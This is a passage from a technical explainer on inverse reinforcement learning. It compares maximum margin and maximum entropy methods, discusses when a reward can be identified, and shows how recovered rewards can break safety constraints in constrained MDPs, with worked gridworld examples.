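This function is convex, but it has kinks where one worst rival replaces another, so it has no gradient there. Ratliff and colleagues use a subgradient instead, which at a kink is the slope of any line that touches the function there and stays below it everywhere else. With $\mu_i^*$ as the worst rival and $q=1$, the update is

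$$g = \lambda w + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \beta_i F_i(\mu_i^* - \mu_i), \qquad w \leftarrow w - \alpha_t\, g,$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the step size. For $q=2$, twice the current slack multiplies each term of the sum. A feature's weight falls if the worst rivals collect more of it than the expert does, and rises if they collect less. Once the expert's own path is the best one under the altered reward, that example no longer affects the update, apart from the general shrinking by $\lambda w$.

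With a small constant step size, the weights quickly approach a region around the optimum but may keep moving inside it. Steps that shrink in proportion to $1/t$ reach the optimum, though more slowly. A general quadratic programming solver could also solve the problem, using state values as extra unknowns in place of the planner, but Ratliff and colleagues found many path-planning problems too large for this approach.

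### Learning routes from maps

Ratliff and colleagues tested the method on maps divided into cells. Each move went to one of the eight neighbouring cells, and the planner was A*, a standard algorithm for finding optimal paths. In one test, the features came from a satellite image sorted into five colour classes. The planner followed roads in a different region after training on a single path that kept to a road, and kept to the trees after training on a path hidden among them.

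Another test used laser measurements from a helicopter flight. On new ground, the learned paths often matched the teacher's, and where they differed they still followed roads and avoided buildings and grass. For comparison, the researchers trained a classifier to predict the next move directly. It typically predicted 70% to 85% of moves correctly, but its paths were poor. Even at 85%, it would have about a 4% chance of getting twenty moves in a row right if its errors were independent. The researchers also had a trainer mark regions of low, medium and high cost, and fitted a cost function to these labels. The resulting paths were clearly worse than those from maximum margin planning, even though the trainer had already seen that method's cost maps.

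Most of this evidence consists of pictures of paths, and the numerical comparison uses the loss that the method was trained to keep low. The tests support the claim that the learned costs make a planner behave like the teacher, but they don't show that the costs measure the teacher's preferences. Ratliff and colleagues don't claim this, and their method doesn't assume that the expert was optimising any reward.

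### An expert who varies

Using a margin assumes that there is a reward under which the observed behaviour is optimal and clearly better than the alternatives. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) object in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that there is often no such reward, because the expert makes mistakes or the model omits something the expert responded to.

Suppose a commuter takes route 1 on 70% of trips and route 2 on 30%. If the routes have rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$, the policy's average reward per trip is $0.7r_1 + 0.3r_2$. Its margin is $-0.3(r_1 - r_2)$ over always taking route 1 and $0.7(r_1 - r_2)$ over always taking route 2. These margins have opposite signs unless $r_1 = r_2$, when both are zero, so no rewards make both positive. Equal rewards make the commuter's policy optimal, but they make every other policy optimal too.

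Slack variables are the natural reply. We can treat every trip as a separate example, with a loss of 1 for taking the other route. Writing $d = r_1 - r_2$ and making $\lambda$ very small, the program with $q = 1$ minimises

$$0.7\max(0,\, 1-d) + 0.3\max(0,\, 1+d).$$

Between $d=-1$ and $d=1$ this equals $1 - 0.4d$, so it falls until $d=1$. It then rises, because the route 1 trips already have their full margin and the route 2 trips need more slack as $d$ grows. The program therefore returns a difference of 1, with no slack for route 1 trips and a slack of 2 for each route 2 trip. This would be a good answer if the route 2 trips were occasional mistakes.

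However, a 90/10 split would also give a difference of 1, so the difference reflects the size of the loss and not how often the commuter took each route. Squared slack ($q=2$) does better because the difference then equals the gap between the two shares, which is 0.4 for the 70/30 split and 0.8 for the 90/10 split. But neither version includes a way to turn the difference back into probabilities. The planner takes route 1 every time, so it cannot reproduce or predict the commuter's variation.

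### Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Ziebart and colleagues model the variation directly. Like Abbeel and Ng, they require the learner's expected features to match the expert's. Among all probability distributions over paths that satisfy this, they choose the one with the highest entropy, $-\sum_\zeta P(\zeta)\log P(\zeta)$, where $\zeta$ now stands for a path. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, so this choice adds no preference between paths beyond what the matching requires. When actions have certain outcomes, the solution has the form

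$$P(\zeta) = \frac{e^{w^\top f_\zeta}}{\sum_{\zeta'} e^{w^\top f_{\zeta'}}},$$

where $f_\zeta$ is the sum of the features along the path. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and a path's probability grows exponentially with its reward. The weights that satisfy the matching condition are also the ones that make the recorded paths most probable. We can find them by repeatedly moving $w$ in the direction

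$$\tilde f - \sum_\zeta P(\zeta) f_\zeta,$$

the expert's average features minus the model's. This closely resembles the update in maximum margin planning, except that an average over all paths replaces the single worst rival.

For the commuter, the formula gives $P(\text{route 1})/P(\text{route 2}) = e^{r_1-r_2}$. Matching the observed shares requires this ratio to be $0.7/0.3$, so

$$r_1 - r_2 = \ln(7/3) \approx 0.85.$$

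The same calculation for other splits shows how differently the methods treat the frequencies. The entries for maximum margin planning again assume a very small $\lambda$.

| Share of trips on route 1 | Margin, $q=1$ | Margin, $q=2$ | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 70% | 1 | 0.4 | 0.85 |
| 90% | 1 | 0.8 | 2.20 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | no finite value |

The last row shows a weakness of maximum entropy. If the expert never varies, as in most of the gridworlds so far, only an infinite difference in reward matches the data exactly, so the method needs a penalty on large weights. An agent that maximises the maximum entropy reward also takes route 1 every time, like the margin planner. To reproduce the 70/30 split, it has to choose routes with the fitted probabilities.

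The 2008 method handles random outcomes, such as slips in a gridworld, only approximately. Its entropy counts the randomness of the slips as well as that of the agent's choices. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that this biases the model towards risky behaviour. A 2010 version instead uses causal entropy, which counts only the randomness of the agent's choices.

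Ziebart and colleagues compared the two approaches on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The road network had over 300,000 segments, which they described by road type, speed, number of lanes and turns. They fitted each model to a fifth of the usable trips, gave it the start and destination of 7,403 others, and compared the routes it predicted with the ones the drivers took.

| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips matched for at least 90% of their distance |
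|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Maximum margin planning improved on the fastest route, and maximum entropy improved by about twice as much or more on both measures. This is good evidence for maximum entropy on varied human behaviour, though Rawat and Rust overstate the result when they write that the method correctly predicted nearly 80% of the paths. The 78.8% figure is the average share of distance predicted correctly, and only 53% of the predicted routes were almost entirely right.

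### Margins in recent work

In their snake experiment, Zhu and colleagues handled an inconsistent expert by solving a separate linear program for each goal. For the commuter, each trip would become a separate segment, with a reward that favours the route taken that day. This would remove the conflict, but the separate rewards wouldn't explain why the commuter switches routes.

The linear program's guaranteed global optimum, which Zhu and colleagues count in its favour, is less of an advantage over the two methods above, because the objective of maximum margin planning is also convex. So is the maximum entropy fitting problem when the reward is linear and actions have deterministic outcomes.

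Researchers have also applied margins to language models, which developers often fine-tune by reinforcement learning from human feedback. This method trains a model to write text that a reward function scores highly. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) tried to recover that reward function from small models trained to avoid toxic language. They treated text from the fine-tuned model as the expert's behaviour and text from the original model as the alternative, and doubled the penalty for wrongly ordered pairs, as Ng and Russell did. The recovered rewards predicted human preferences with up to 85% accuracy. But the researchers removed the expert's mistakes from the data by using only non-toxic text from the fine-tuned model and only toxic text from the original, so the result provides little evidence about how margins cope with those mistakes.

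In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) instead count the fine-tuned model's text as the better one in every pair. Their basic loss is $\max(0, M - \Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward within a pair and $M$ is the required margin. They give extra weight and a larger margin to "failures", which are pairs that the current reward orders wrongly or barely separates, or texts that it classifies differently from a toxicity label. They also built a maximum entropy version and compared both on a model with 410 million parameters. The AUC in the table is the chance that the recovered reward scores a random acceptable text above a random unacceptable one. The distance measures how far the recovered scores are from the true ones after removing differences in scale and offset, so lower is better.

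| Method | AUC | Distance to true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.894 | 0.686 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Margin, failures found from labels | 0.904 | 0.669 |
| Maximum entropy, failures found from labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Margin, failures found from small differences | 0.898 | 0.850 |
| Maximum entropy, failures found from small differences | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The plain margin method had a slightly better AUC and distance here than plain maximum entropy. Concentrating on failures improved the AUC in every case, but without labels it moved the recovered reward further from the true one. Patel and colleagues write that the version without labels achieved the lowest distance, which contradicts their results. The failure-aware rewards were still useful for training. When they fine-tuned a model with one, it produced toxic text about 6% of the time, compared with 9% for a standard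 recovered reward and 4% for the true reward.

Patel and colleagues also prove that stricter margins on failures leave fewer possible rewards, and conclude that this reduces the ambiguity of IRL. The proof is correct for the margin version, but the conclusion doesn't follow if the reward is linear, as they assume. Any reward that orders all the pairs correctly will meet the stricter margins once we multiply it by a large enough number, and the multiplication doesn't change which text it ranks higher. They acknowledge that a small difference may reflect an ambiguous preference instead of an error. For the commuter, every trip on route 2 would count as a failure under a reward that favours route 1, and the larger margin would push the reward towards the less frequent choice.

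Rawat and Rust favour the probabilistic methods in their review, which compares IRL with economists' models of repeated choices. They argue that margin methods assume the demonstration is clearly better than the alternatives, while real demonstrations are noisy and the features always miss something. They also report that Ng and Russell's program corresponds to finding the most probable reward in a Bayesian model with a prior that rewards are sparse.

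The economists' models lead to nearly the same formulas as maximum entropy with causal entropy, but they attribute the variation to influences the researcher can't see and assume that people always choose the best option. If $\sigma$ is the scale of these hidden influences, the commuter's reward difference is $\sigma\ln(7/3)$, which is 0.85 only when $\sigma = 1$. On this reading, the trips on route 2 aren't mistakes, because something like an errand may have made that route the better one on those days. The shares are 70% and 30% under either explanation, so we can't tell from them whether a machine that always took route 1 would improve on the commuter or miss the errands.

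## Why many rewards explain the same behaviour

The commuter's choices left the reward uncertain because they varied, but many rewards can also explain an expert that never varies, even if it behaves optimally and we know its action in every state. Rescaling the reward does not change the optimal policies, and neither does potential shaping, which adds a term built from a function of the state. The consistency conditions are inequalities, so many different rewards can satisfy them, and the expert's behaviour provides little evidence about states it never visits. This ambiguity matters little while the agent stays in the expert's environment, but in a new environment it can lead the agent somewhere the expert would never go.

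### Rescaling and potential shaping

Multiplying a reward by a positive number leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged in any environment, and so does adding a constant if the process never ends. The scale matters only when we combine the reward with something measured in other units, such as a second reward.

For potential shaping, we choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch recount in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), that this leaves the optimal policies the same in every MDP. The reason is that the added terms telescope. Over the first $T$ steps of a path they come to

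$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

The potentials between the first and last states cancel, and $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ shrinks to zero as the path gets longer. The total discounted reward of every path from $s_0$ therefore falls by exactly $\Phi(s_0)$.

Shaping can make a reward almost unrecognisable without changing the optimal policy. In the corridor with the true reward (0, 0, 1), with the state values 8.1, 9 and 10 as the potential, the shaped reward for going right is 0 in every cell, and the rewards for going left from cells 1, 2 and 3 are −0.81, −1.71 and −0.9. The shaped reward no longer rewards being in the goal cell and only penalises going left.

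Whether this reward still works in a changed environment depends on how we store it. If we store the potential and compute the added term from the cells the agent actually moves between, the sum telescopes under any transitions. But if we store only the six numbers, one for each cell and action, and then swap the controls so that "right" moves the agent left, the agent will keep choosing "right" and end up against the left wall. Starting from cell 2, it earns a true return of 0 instead of 9.

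Ng and Russell's linear program mostly avoids this problem because its rewards depend only on the state. Shaping preserves this property only if all moves from a cell lead to the same expected potential. The agent can reach cells 1 and 2 from cell 1, and cells 1 and 3 from cell 2, so all three potentials must be equal and shaping can only add a constant to the reward.

An exception is a grid that wraps around at its edges, with an even number of rows and columns and no option to stay put. If we colour it like a chessboard, every move takes the agent to a cell of the other colour. We can then add $c$ to the reward of every black cell and subtract $c/\gamma$ from the reward of every white cell without changing which policies are optimal. Cao and colleagues call an MDP "reward-decomposable" if it has no division of this kind. Ordinary grids are reward-decomposable because an agent that pushes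 against an outer wall stays on the same colour.

### Slack and unvisited states

The reward (0, 0.9, 1) is also consistent with the expert that always goes right, even though rescaling and shaping can't produce it from the corridor's true reward, because they would keep the rewards of cells 1 and 2 equal. If we fix cells 1 and 3 at their true rewards of 0 and 1, cell 2's reward $R_2$ can be anything from −9 to 1. The consistency conditions require only that going right be at least as good as going left, and going right is so much better that $R_2$ can vary widely before the order changes.

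The rewards of unvisited states are even less constrained. If we only observe the expert starting in cell 2 and going right, and the other two cells have their true rewards, cell 1 can have any reward up to 1, so −1,000 fits the recording as well as 0.95 does. Learning what the expert would do in cell 1 lowers the upper limit only to 0.9. The reward of a cell added after the recording has no upper or lower limit.

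### A longer corridor

Suppose we train one agent on the true reward and another on (0, 0.9, 1). We then allow both agents to stay put as well as move, and add two cells with reward 0 between cells 2 and 3 of the corridor.

Under the true reward, staying in cell 2 forever is worth 0. Walking to the goal takes three steps and is worth $0.9^3 \times 10 = 7.29$, so the agent walks to the goal. Under the wrong reward, staying is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$. If the agent leaves, it collects 0.9 in cell 2, nothing in the new cells and then the discounted goal reward, for a total of $0.9 + 7.29 = 8.19$. The agent therefore stays in cell 2 and never reaches the goal, although the wrong reward explained the expert's behaviour perfectly.

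Neither change alone would have this effect. If the agent could stay put but there were no new cells, leaving would be worth 9.9 and staying 9. If there were new cells but no option to stay, the best way to linger would be to move back and forth between cell 2 and a neighbour, which would be worth only 4.7. With $n$ new cells and the option to stay, the agent stays whenever $R_2$ is above $0.9^n$, so any positive reward for cell 2 keeps the agent from the goal if the corridor is long enough.

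Ng and Russell's program would not return (0, 0.9, 1), because raising $R_2$ reduces the margin. For small $\lambda$ it returns (−1, −1, 1), which is equivalent to the true reward as long as the corridor has only those three cells. But if we add a cell and give it a reward of 0, the agent prefers it to cells 1 and 2. The new cell's reward corresponds to 0.5 on the scale of the true reward, where cells 1 and 2 have 0 and the goal has 1.

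In the longer corridor this does no harm, because the new cells are on the way to the goal. Suppose instead that someone builds a second route from cell 1 to cell 3, one step longer than the first, through two new cells. For an agent that starts in cell 1, the two rewards rank the routes differently:

| Reward of cells 1, 2 and 3 | Route through cell 2 | Route through the new cells |
|---|---|---|
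| (0, 0, 1) | 8.1 | 7.29 |
| (−1, −1, 1) | 6.2 | 6.29 |

The agent with the recovered reward takes the longer route, through cells the expert gave no information about. If those cells are harmless, the agent loses 10% of the true return, and if they contain a hazard, it loses more. Giving the new cells −1 as well would restore the correct order, but the program's output doesn't show which number is neutral.

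Whether an ambiguity matters depends on how we want to use the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compares data sources and uses on this basis. The invariances of a data source are the changes to the reward that would leave even an infinite amount of its data the same. The invariances of a use, such as planning in a particular environment, are the changes to the reward that leave its result the same. The data are sufficient for a use if every change that leaves the data the same also leaves the result the same.

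Raising $R_2$ from 0 to 0.9 doesn't change the expert's policy in the original corridor, but it does change the best plan in the longer one, so demonstrations from the original corridor aren't enough for planning in the longer one. Trajectory comparisons, which Skalse and colleagues also analyse, could provide the missing information. For example, if the designer judged a step in cell 1 and a step in cell 2 to be equally good, this would rule out a reward of 0.9 for cell 2.

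### What an expert's probabilities reveal

Cao and colleagues show that much of the ambiguity disappears if the expert randomises in a known way. They assume an entropy-regularised expert, which maximises its reward plus a bonus of $\tau$ times the entropy of its action probabilities at each step. Such an expert takes every action with some probability and prefers better actions:

$$\pi(a|s) = e^{(Q(s,a) - V(s))/\tau},$$

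where $Q$ and $V$ include the future bonuses. Taking logarithms and writing out $Q$ gives the reward:

$$R(s,a) = \tau\log\pi(a|s) + V(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V(s').$$

We can estimate $\pi$ from a long recording, but we can't observe $V$. Cao and colleagues prove that we can choose $V$ freely, and that each choice gives exactly one reward that produces the observed policy. Two such rewards differ only by potential shaping, with the difference between their value functions as the potential. We can tell from the probabilities how strongly the expert prefers an action, as well as which one it prefers, so there is no slack. The expert also eventually tries everything it can reach, so unvisited states are no longer a problem.

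Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ rewards. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so they provide only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, which leaves $n$ unknowns free. Kang presents an assumption that economists use to determine them, due to Magnac and Thesmar, which is that the reward of one action, called the anchor action, is known in every state. This supplies the $n$ missing numbers and turns the formula above into a set of linear equations for $V$. If the assumed anchor rewards are wrong, the result is a shaped version of the true reward, which leads to the same behaviour as long as the transitions don't change.

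With rewards on cells, the corridor doesn't need an anchor. Subtracting the formula for left from the formula for right removes the reward:

$$\tau\log\frac{\pi(\text{right}|s)}{\pi(\text{left}|s)} = \gamma\big(V(s_{\text{right}}) - V(s_{\text{left}})\big).$$

Here $s_{\text{right}}$ and $s_{\text{left}}$ are the cells to which the two moves lead. An optimal expert that never randomises reveals only the sign of each difference in value, but the entropy-regularised expert reveals its size. Solving the equations for $\tau = 1$ shows that two rewards with the same optimal policy produce different behaviour:

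| Reward | Goes right from cell 1 | From cell 2 | From cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 67% | 85% | 74% |
| (0, 0.9, 1) | 74% | 81% | 59% |

The percentages in the first row imply that the values of cells 2 and 3 are 0.79 and 1.94 above cell 1's. Putting these differences into the formula for the reward gives cells 1 and 2 the same reward and cell 3 one more, so we have the true reward up to a constant. Cao and colleagues prove that this works in an MDP without random outcomes exactly when the MDP is reward-decomposable. It also requires knowing $\tau$, because doubling both $\tau$ and the reward leaves the behaviour the same, so the reward's scale is ambiguous if $\tau$ is unknown.

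### When a second environment is enough

If the reward can depend on the action as well as the state, behaviour in one environment is consistent with any value function $V$. Cao and colleagues prove that observing behaviour under the same reward in a second environment, or with a second discount factor, can determine the reward up to a constant. Each environment has its own unknown value function, but both must give the same reward. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, this gives $nk$ equations in $2n$ unknowns, so there are more equations than unknowns when there are more than two actions.

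*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the requirement for identifying the reward in terms of shaping. Identification fails if one potential in the first environment and another in the second produce the same shaped reward, apart from potentials that only add a constant.

The corridor meets the requirement easily. Working through the equations shows that it is enough to observe two experts with the same reward but different discount factors, or one expert both with and without slipping. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) also studies experts that differ only in their discount factors, and sets of three environments.

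In practice, the two environments also need to differ enough for the reward to be estimated accurately. Cao and colleagues point out that the equations can have a unique solution and still be badly conditioned, so small errors in the estimated probabilities cause large errors in the reward. Discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89 would be enough in theory, but would require very accurate estimates of the probabilities.

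A known end time can replace the second environment if the reward stays the same over time. Near the end, the expert has little future left to consider, so its choices depend more on immediate rewards. In the corridor, the expert's action probabilities in three-step episodes from cell 1 are enough to identify the reward up to a constant, if we know the reward for the final position.

These proofs cover finite sets of states and actions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends reward identifiability to general spaces, including continuous ones, for entropy-regularised experts with a finite horizon. It also shows that, for rewards linear in known features, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to one over the number of recordings. This error measure gives more importance to combinations of weights that the data determine well,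 so the result doesn't guarantee accuracy for combinations that the data leave undetermined.

### Why the theorems don't apply to margin methods

Maximum margin methods usually assume an optimal expert, and in most of the gridworlds so far the expert has a deterministic policy. The formula for the reward is then undefined because it contains the logarithm of a zero probability. As $\tau$ falls towards zero, the expert's probabilities approach 0 and 1, and only the order of the actions remains. Cao and colleagues conclude that very little can be said about the reward in that case.

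Observing an optimal expert in more environments still helps, but in a different way. Each environment adds inequalities and makes the cone of consistent rewards smaller. Fix the rewards of all cells except cell 2 at their true values, and consider a corridor with $n$ new cells. If the expert leaves cell 2, $R_2$ is at most $0.9^n$. If it also goes right from cell 1, $R_2$ is at least $-10 \times 0.9^{n+1}$, which is −9 in the original corridor, where $n$ is 0. Observing the expert in increasingly long corridors would therefore bring both limits towards zero.

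According to Cao and colleagues, Amin and Singh proved in 2016 that suitably chosen environments can identify a state-only reward up to its scale and a constant. The experimenter must be able to choose those environments and observe the expert in each one. When a margin program receives only one policy from one grid, its objective still determines which reward it returns from the cone of rewards that explain that policy.

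### Averaging the consistent rewards

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, look for the best choice when no further data are available. They call planning with an arbitrary consistent reward optimistic, because it works only if the guess is right. Planning for the worst consistent reward can be too cautious and hard to compute. They recommend the policy that does best on average over the consistent rewards.

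Return is linear in the reward, so a policy's average return over many rewards equals its return under the average reward. The agent can therefore plan with a single reward, the centroid of the set. The set of consistent rewards is unbounded, so we first have to choose which part of it to average over.

Giving equal weight to all rewards with entries between −1 and 1 favours some policies over others. In the corridor with rewards on cells, two of the eight deterministic policies, including the one that goes right, left and right, are optimal only under constant rewards, so they would have zero probability. Lazzati and Metelli use rewards on state-action pairs, where every policy has some probability, and prove that these probabilities can still be unequal. They instead limit the size of the values and of the gaps between actions, which gives every deterministic policy the same probability.

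The resulting centroid assigns a reward of 1 to the expert's action in each state the expert visited, and 0 to all other actions in that state. In an unvisited state, every action gets a reward of 1 divided by the number of actions. We can compute this without the transition probabilities, using only recordings that include every state the expert visits. If the expert visits 100 states and passes through the rarest in 10% of its runs, 76 recordings are enough to include them all with 95% confidence, as long as each lasts at least as many steps as the MDP has states.

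In the longer corridor, the centroid leads the agent to the goal. If we count staying put as an action the expert never chose, leaving cell 2 for the goal is worth 8.86, while the best alternative, shuttling between cell 2 and the first new cell, is worth 6.84. But with eight or more new cells, shuttling is worth more and the agent never reaches the goal. Swapping the controls in the original corridor makes the centroid fail in the same way as the shaped reward that only penalised going left. The agent collects 1 per step by choosing "right", which now takes it to the left wall.

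Lazzati and Metelli test a similar change on a 10 by 10 grid. The expert moves right for a few steps and then stops. In the new grid, each of the four arrow actions moves the agent in the opposite direction, and some runs also have forbidden cells. Planning with the centroid gives nearly the same behaviour as a policy designed to match, as closely as possible, the expert's discounted visits to each cell-action pair. Lazzati and Metelli describe both as attempts to replay the expert's actions.

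The researchers compared the agent's visits with the expert's, so the result doesn't show that the agent does well under the expert's true reward. If the expert moved right to reach a particular cell, replaying its actions with reversed controls won't get the agent there. Russell originally argued for inferring a reward because copied actions fail when the environment changes, and the centroid brings back much of that weakness.

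For entropy-regularised experts, the centroid is $\log\pi(a|s)$, up to scale and a constant. Cao and colleagues' formula gives the same reward when $V$ is zero everywhere. They describe setting $V$ to zero as treating the expert as myopic, because it attributes each action's entire appeal to its immediate reward. Using the centroid therefore involves a strong assumption about why the expert acts, even though the centroid is neutral between policies.

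### Assuming that the reward is simple

We can also choose from the consistent rewards by assuming the true one is simple, as Ng and Russell did with their penalty on nonzero entries. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea to rewards that change over time, again for an entropy-regularised expert with a finite horizon. If every time step can have its own reward, we can choose the value function freely at each step, so almost any explanation fits, including one in which the expert's goal changes constantly.

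Shehab and colleagues therefore look for the reward that explains the behaviour with the fewest changes over time. Their algorithm works backwards from the last time step. It finds the longest final interval that a single reward can explain, starts a new interval where that reward fails, and repeats until it reaches the beginning. Finding the sparsest solution to a set of linear equations is generally hard, but they prove that this procedure always finds the minimum number of changes in polynomial time.

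In the greedy snake experiment, the researchers had to give the linear program the times at which the reward moved. The new algorithm finds such times itself, but it needs the expert's action probabilities at every time step, which are much harder to obtain than one recorded path. Within each interval, it also accepts any reward that fits, so a short interval can leave the same ambiguity as before.

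Shehab and colleagues also assume that a few features can express the rewards at all time steps. Their method has to find these features, whereas Abbeel and Ng's starts with known ones. If we write the rewards as a table with one column per time step, the number of features needed is the table's rank. Minimising rank is hard, so they minimise a convex substitute. In several gridworlds, they report rewards that are easier to interpret and transfer better than those of existing methods.

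Such results depend on the true reward being as simple as the method assumes. If an expert's preferences drifted gradually, the method would still infer a reward with a few abrupt changes if such a reward fit the expert's behaviour. Ng and Russell's penalty led to a similar error in the corridor, where the inferred reward omitted the hazard in cell 1.

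## Why a recovered reward can break a safety constraint

In the examples so far, a consistent reward did harm only after the environment changed. But the expert may also have to obey a limit, such as a cap on how often it may enter a certain cell. A reward can perfectly explain the behaviour of an expert that obeys the cap and still have optimal policies that exceed it, even in the environment where we observed the expert.

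### Constrained MDPs

The usual model of such limits is the constrained MDP (CMDP). It adds cost functions $c_1, \dots, c_n$ to an ordinary MDP and gives each one a budget $\xi_j$. The agent then solves

$$\max_\pi\ \text{return}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_j(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} m^\pi(s,a)\, c_j(s,a) \;\le\; \xi_j \ \text{ for every } j.$$

The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) describes a CMDP as an MDP with several reward functions, where one sets the objective and the others restrict the policies. Like return, each total cost $J_j$ is linear in the occupancy measure, so planning is still a linear program, with one extra inequality per budget.

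A budget limits the expected total cost, so a single run may exceed it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls a constraint hard if its budget equals the lowest cost that any trajectory can have, usually zero, and soft if the budget is higher. With a soft budget of 0.5, an agent may accept a 0.4% chance of an accident with a cost of 100, because the expected cost is 0.4. In this literature and below, a "safe" policy keeps every expected cost within its budget.

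### Why the best safe policy may have to be random

Every ordinary MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, but a CMDP may not. Suppose an agent chooses between two routes on each trip. Route L gives a reward of 1 but passes through a limited cell, which adds a cost of 1. Route F gives a reward of 0.6 and has no cost. If the budget is an average cost of 0.5 per trip, the agent can take L on at most half of its trips. The only safe deterministic policy is therefore to always take F, for an average reward of 0.6. Taking each route half the time uses the whole budget and gives an average reward of 0.8, the highest of any safe policy.

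The occupancy measures of all policies form a polytope whose corners belong to deterministic policies, and a linear objective has an optimum at a corner. A budget constraint cuts off part of the polytope and creates new corners, which belong to mixtures of the original deterministic policies. According to the textbook chapter *Reinforcement Learning* (2015), the optimal policy has to randomise in at most as many states as there are constraints. For a continuous-time version of the problem, *Discounted continuous-time constrained Markov decision processes in Polish spaces* (2012) gives conditions under which a mixture of $N+1$ policies is enough for $N$ constraints.

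In a gridworld, the best safe policy usually has to be random. Suppose the best policy without the budgets exceeds at least one of them. The best safe policy must then use up at least one budget completely. If it had something left in all of them, the agent could mix in a little of the better, unsafe policy and earn more reward while staying within the budgets. But a finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, so their total costs take only finitely many values. Unless a budget happens to equal one of these values, the best safe policy is random.

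This changes when the states form a continuum. *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak, 2018) proves that a deterministic optimal policy exists when no single state has a positive probability, either at the start or after a move. The agent can then use irrelevant details of the state in place of a coin flip. A gridworld has no such details, but if the state included the exact time of departure, for example, the agent could take L whenever it left before the median time.

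### Lindner and colleagues' first proposition

David Lindner and colleagues build on this difference between MDPs and CMDPs in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*. They state in Proposition 1 that for some CMDPs, every reward an IRL algorithm returns for any optimal expert policy gives an MDP in which some optimal policies are unsafe.

Their example has one state, two actions and a discount factor of 0, so only the current choice counts. Each action has its own cost function, which is 1 for that action and 0 for the other, and both budgets are ½. The proof takes four steps:

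1. The agent may take each action with a probability of at most ½. The two probabilities add up to 1, so the only safe policy chooses between the actions with equal probability, and the expert must follow it whatever its true reward is.
2. An IRL algorithm returns a reward that matches the expert's occupancy measure. If one action had a higher reward, always taking it would beat randomising, so the recovered reward must be the same for both.
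3. Every MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, and so does the MDP with the recovered reward.
4. A deterministic policy takes one of the actions every time, which costs twice that action's budget.

The proof's claim about IRL algorithms isn't true of all of them. When the commuter in the earlier example split its trips evenly between two routes, Abbeel and Ng's final weights favoured route 2, and only the mixture of policies matched the commuter. The proof still holds without the claim, because no deterministic policy in this CMDP is safe, so every reward has an unsafe optimal policy, including the expert's true reward. The example therefore shows that no reward can guarantee that an optimal policy stays within both budgets. This problem comes more from MDPs themselves than from how IRL infers rewards.

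The two-route example, a variation on theirs, does depend on what the IRL method returns, because "always F" is both deterministic and safe. The expert takes each route half the time, which is optimal in an ordinary MDP only if both routes have the same reward. "Always L" is then optimal too, but it uses twice the safety budget. An agent that happens to choose "always F" stays safe, but it earns 0.6 under the true reward, compared with the expert's 0.8. The recovered reward does not favour the expert's even split over either of these policies.

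Lindner and colleagues claim only that such CMDPs exist, but the same facts support a broader conclusion that isn't in their paper. Suppose the expert is optimal in its CMDP and uses up some budget, and no deterministic policy costs exactly that much. We can write the expert's policy as a mixture of deterministic policies. Under a consistent reward, the expert earns the highest possible return, so every policy in the mixture must earn it too. Their average cost equals the budget but none costs exactly that much, so at least one exceeds the budget. In a finite CMDP, then, whenever the budgets rule out every policy that would otherwise be optimal, every consistent reward has an unsafe optimal policy, apart from exceptional values of the budgets.

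### The same problem in a gridworld

Two changes turn the earlier 2 by 2 grid into such a case. The agent still starts in A and reaches the goal G, which has reward 1, through either B or C, with $\gamma = 0.9$. But C now has a reward of −0.5, and B is a limited cell with a budget of 0.45 discounted visits. The route through B has a value of 8.1 and involves 0.9 discounted visits to B, while the route through C has a value of 7.65. The best safe policy takes each route half the time.

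Since the expert uses both routes, a consistent reward must give B and C the same value. We can enter either move from A as the expert's action in Ng and Russell's program and add $R_B = R_C$ as a constraint, as we did for the tied routes. For any $\lambda$ between 1 and 2, the program returns a reward of 1 for G and 0 for the other cells.

The recovered reward omits the drawback of C because the limit on B offset it, so the routes through B and C are tied. Most planners break ties by the order in which the program lists the actions. If "right" comes before "down", the agent always goes through B and visits it twice as often as permitted.

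### A budget acts as a price that changes with the reward

Sometimes we know what the expert was trying to achieve and want to learn only the safety rules, so that we can apply them to other tasks. We can't always do this by learning a penalty and adding it to the reward of each new task. Proposition 2 in Lindner and colleagues' paper shows that even for two tasks with known rewards, there may be no single penalty that works for both.

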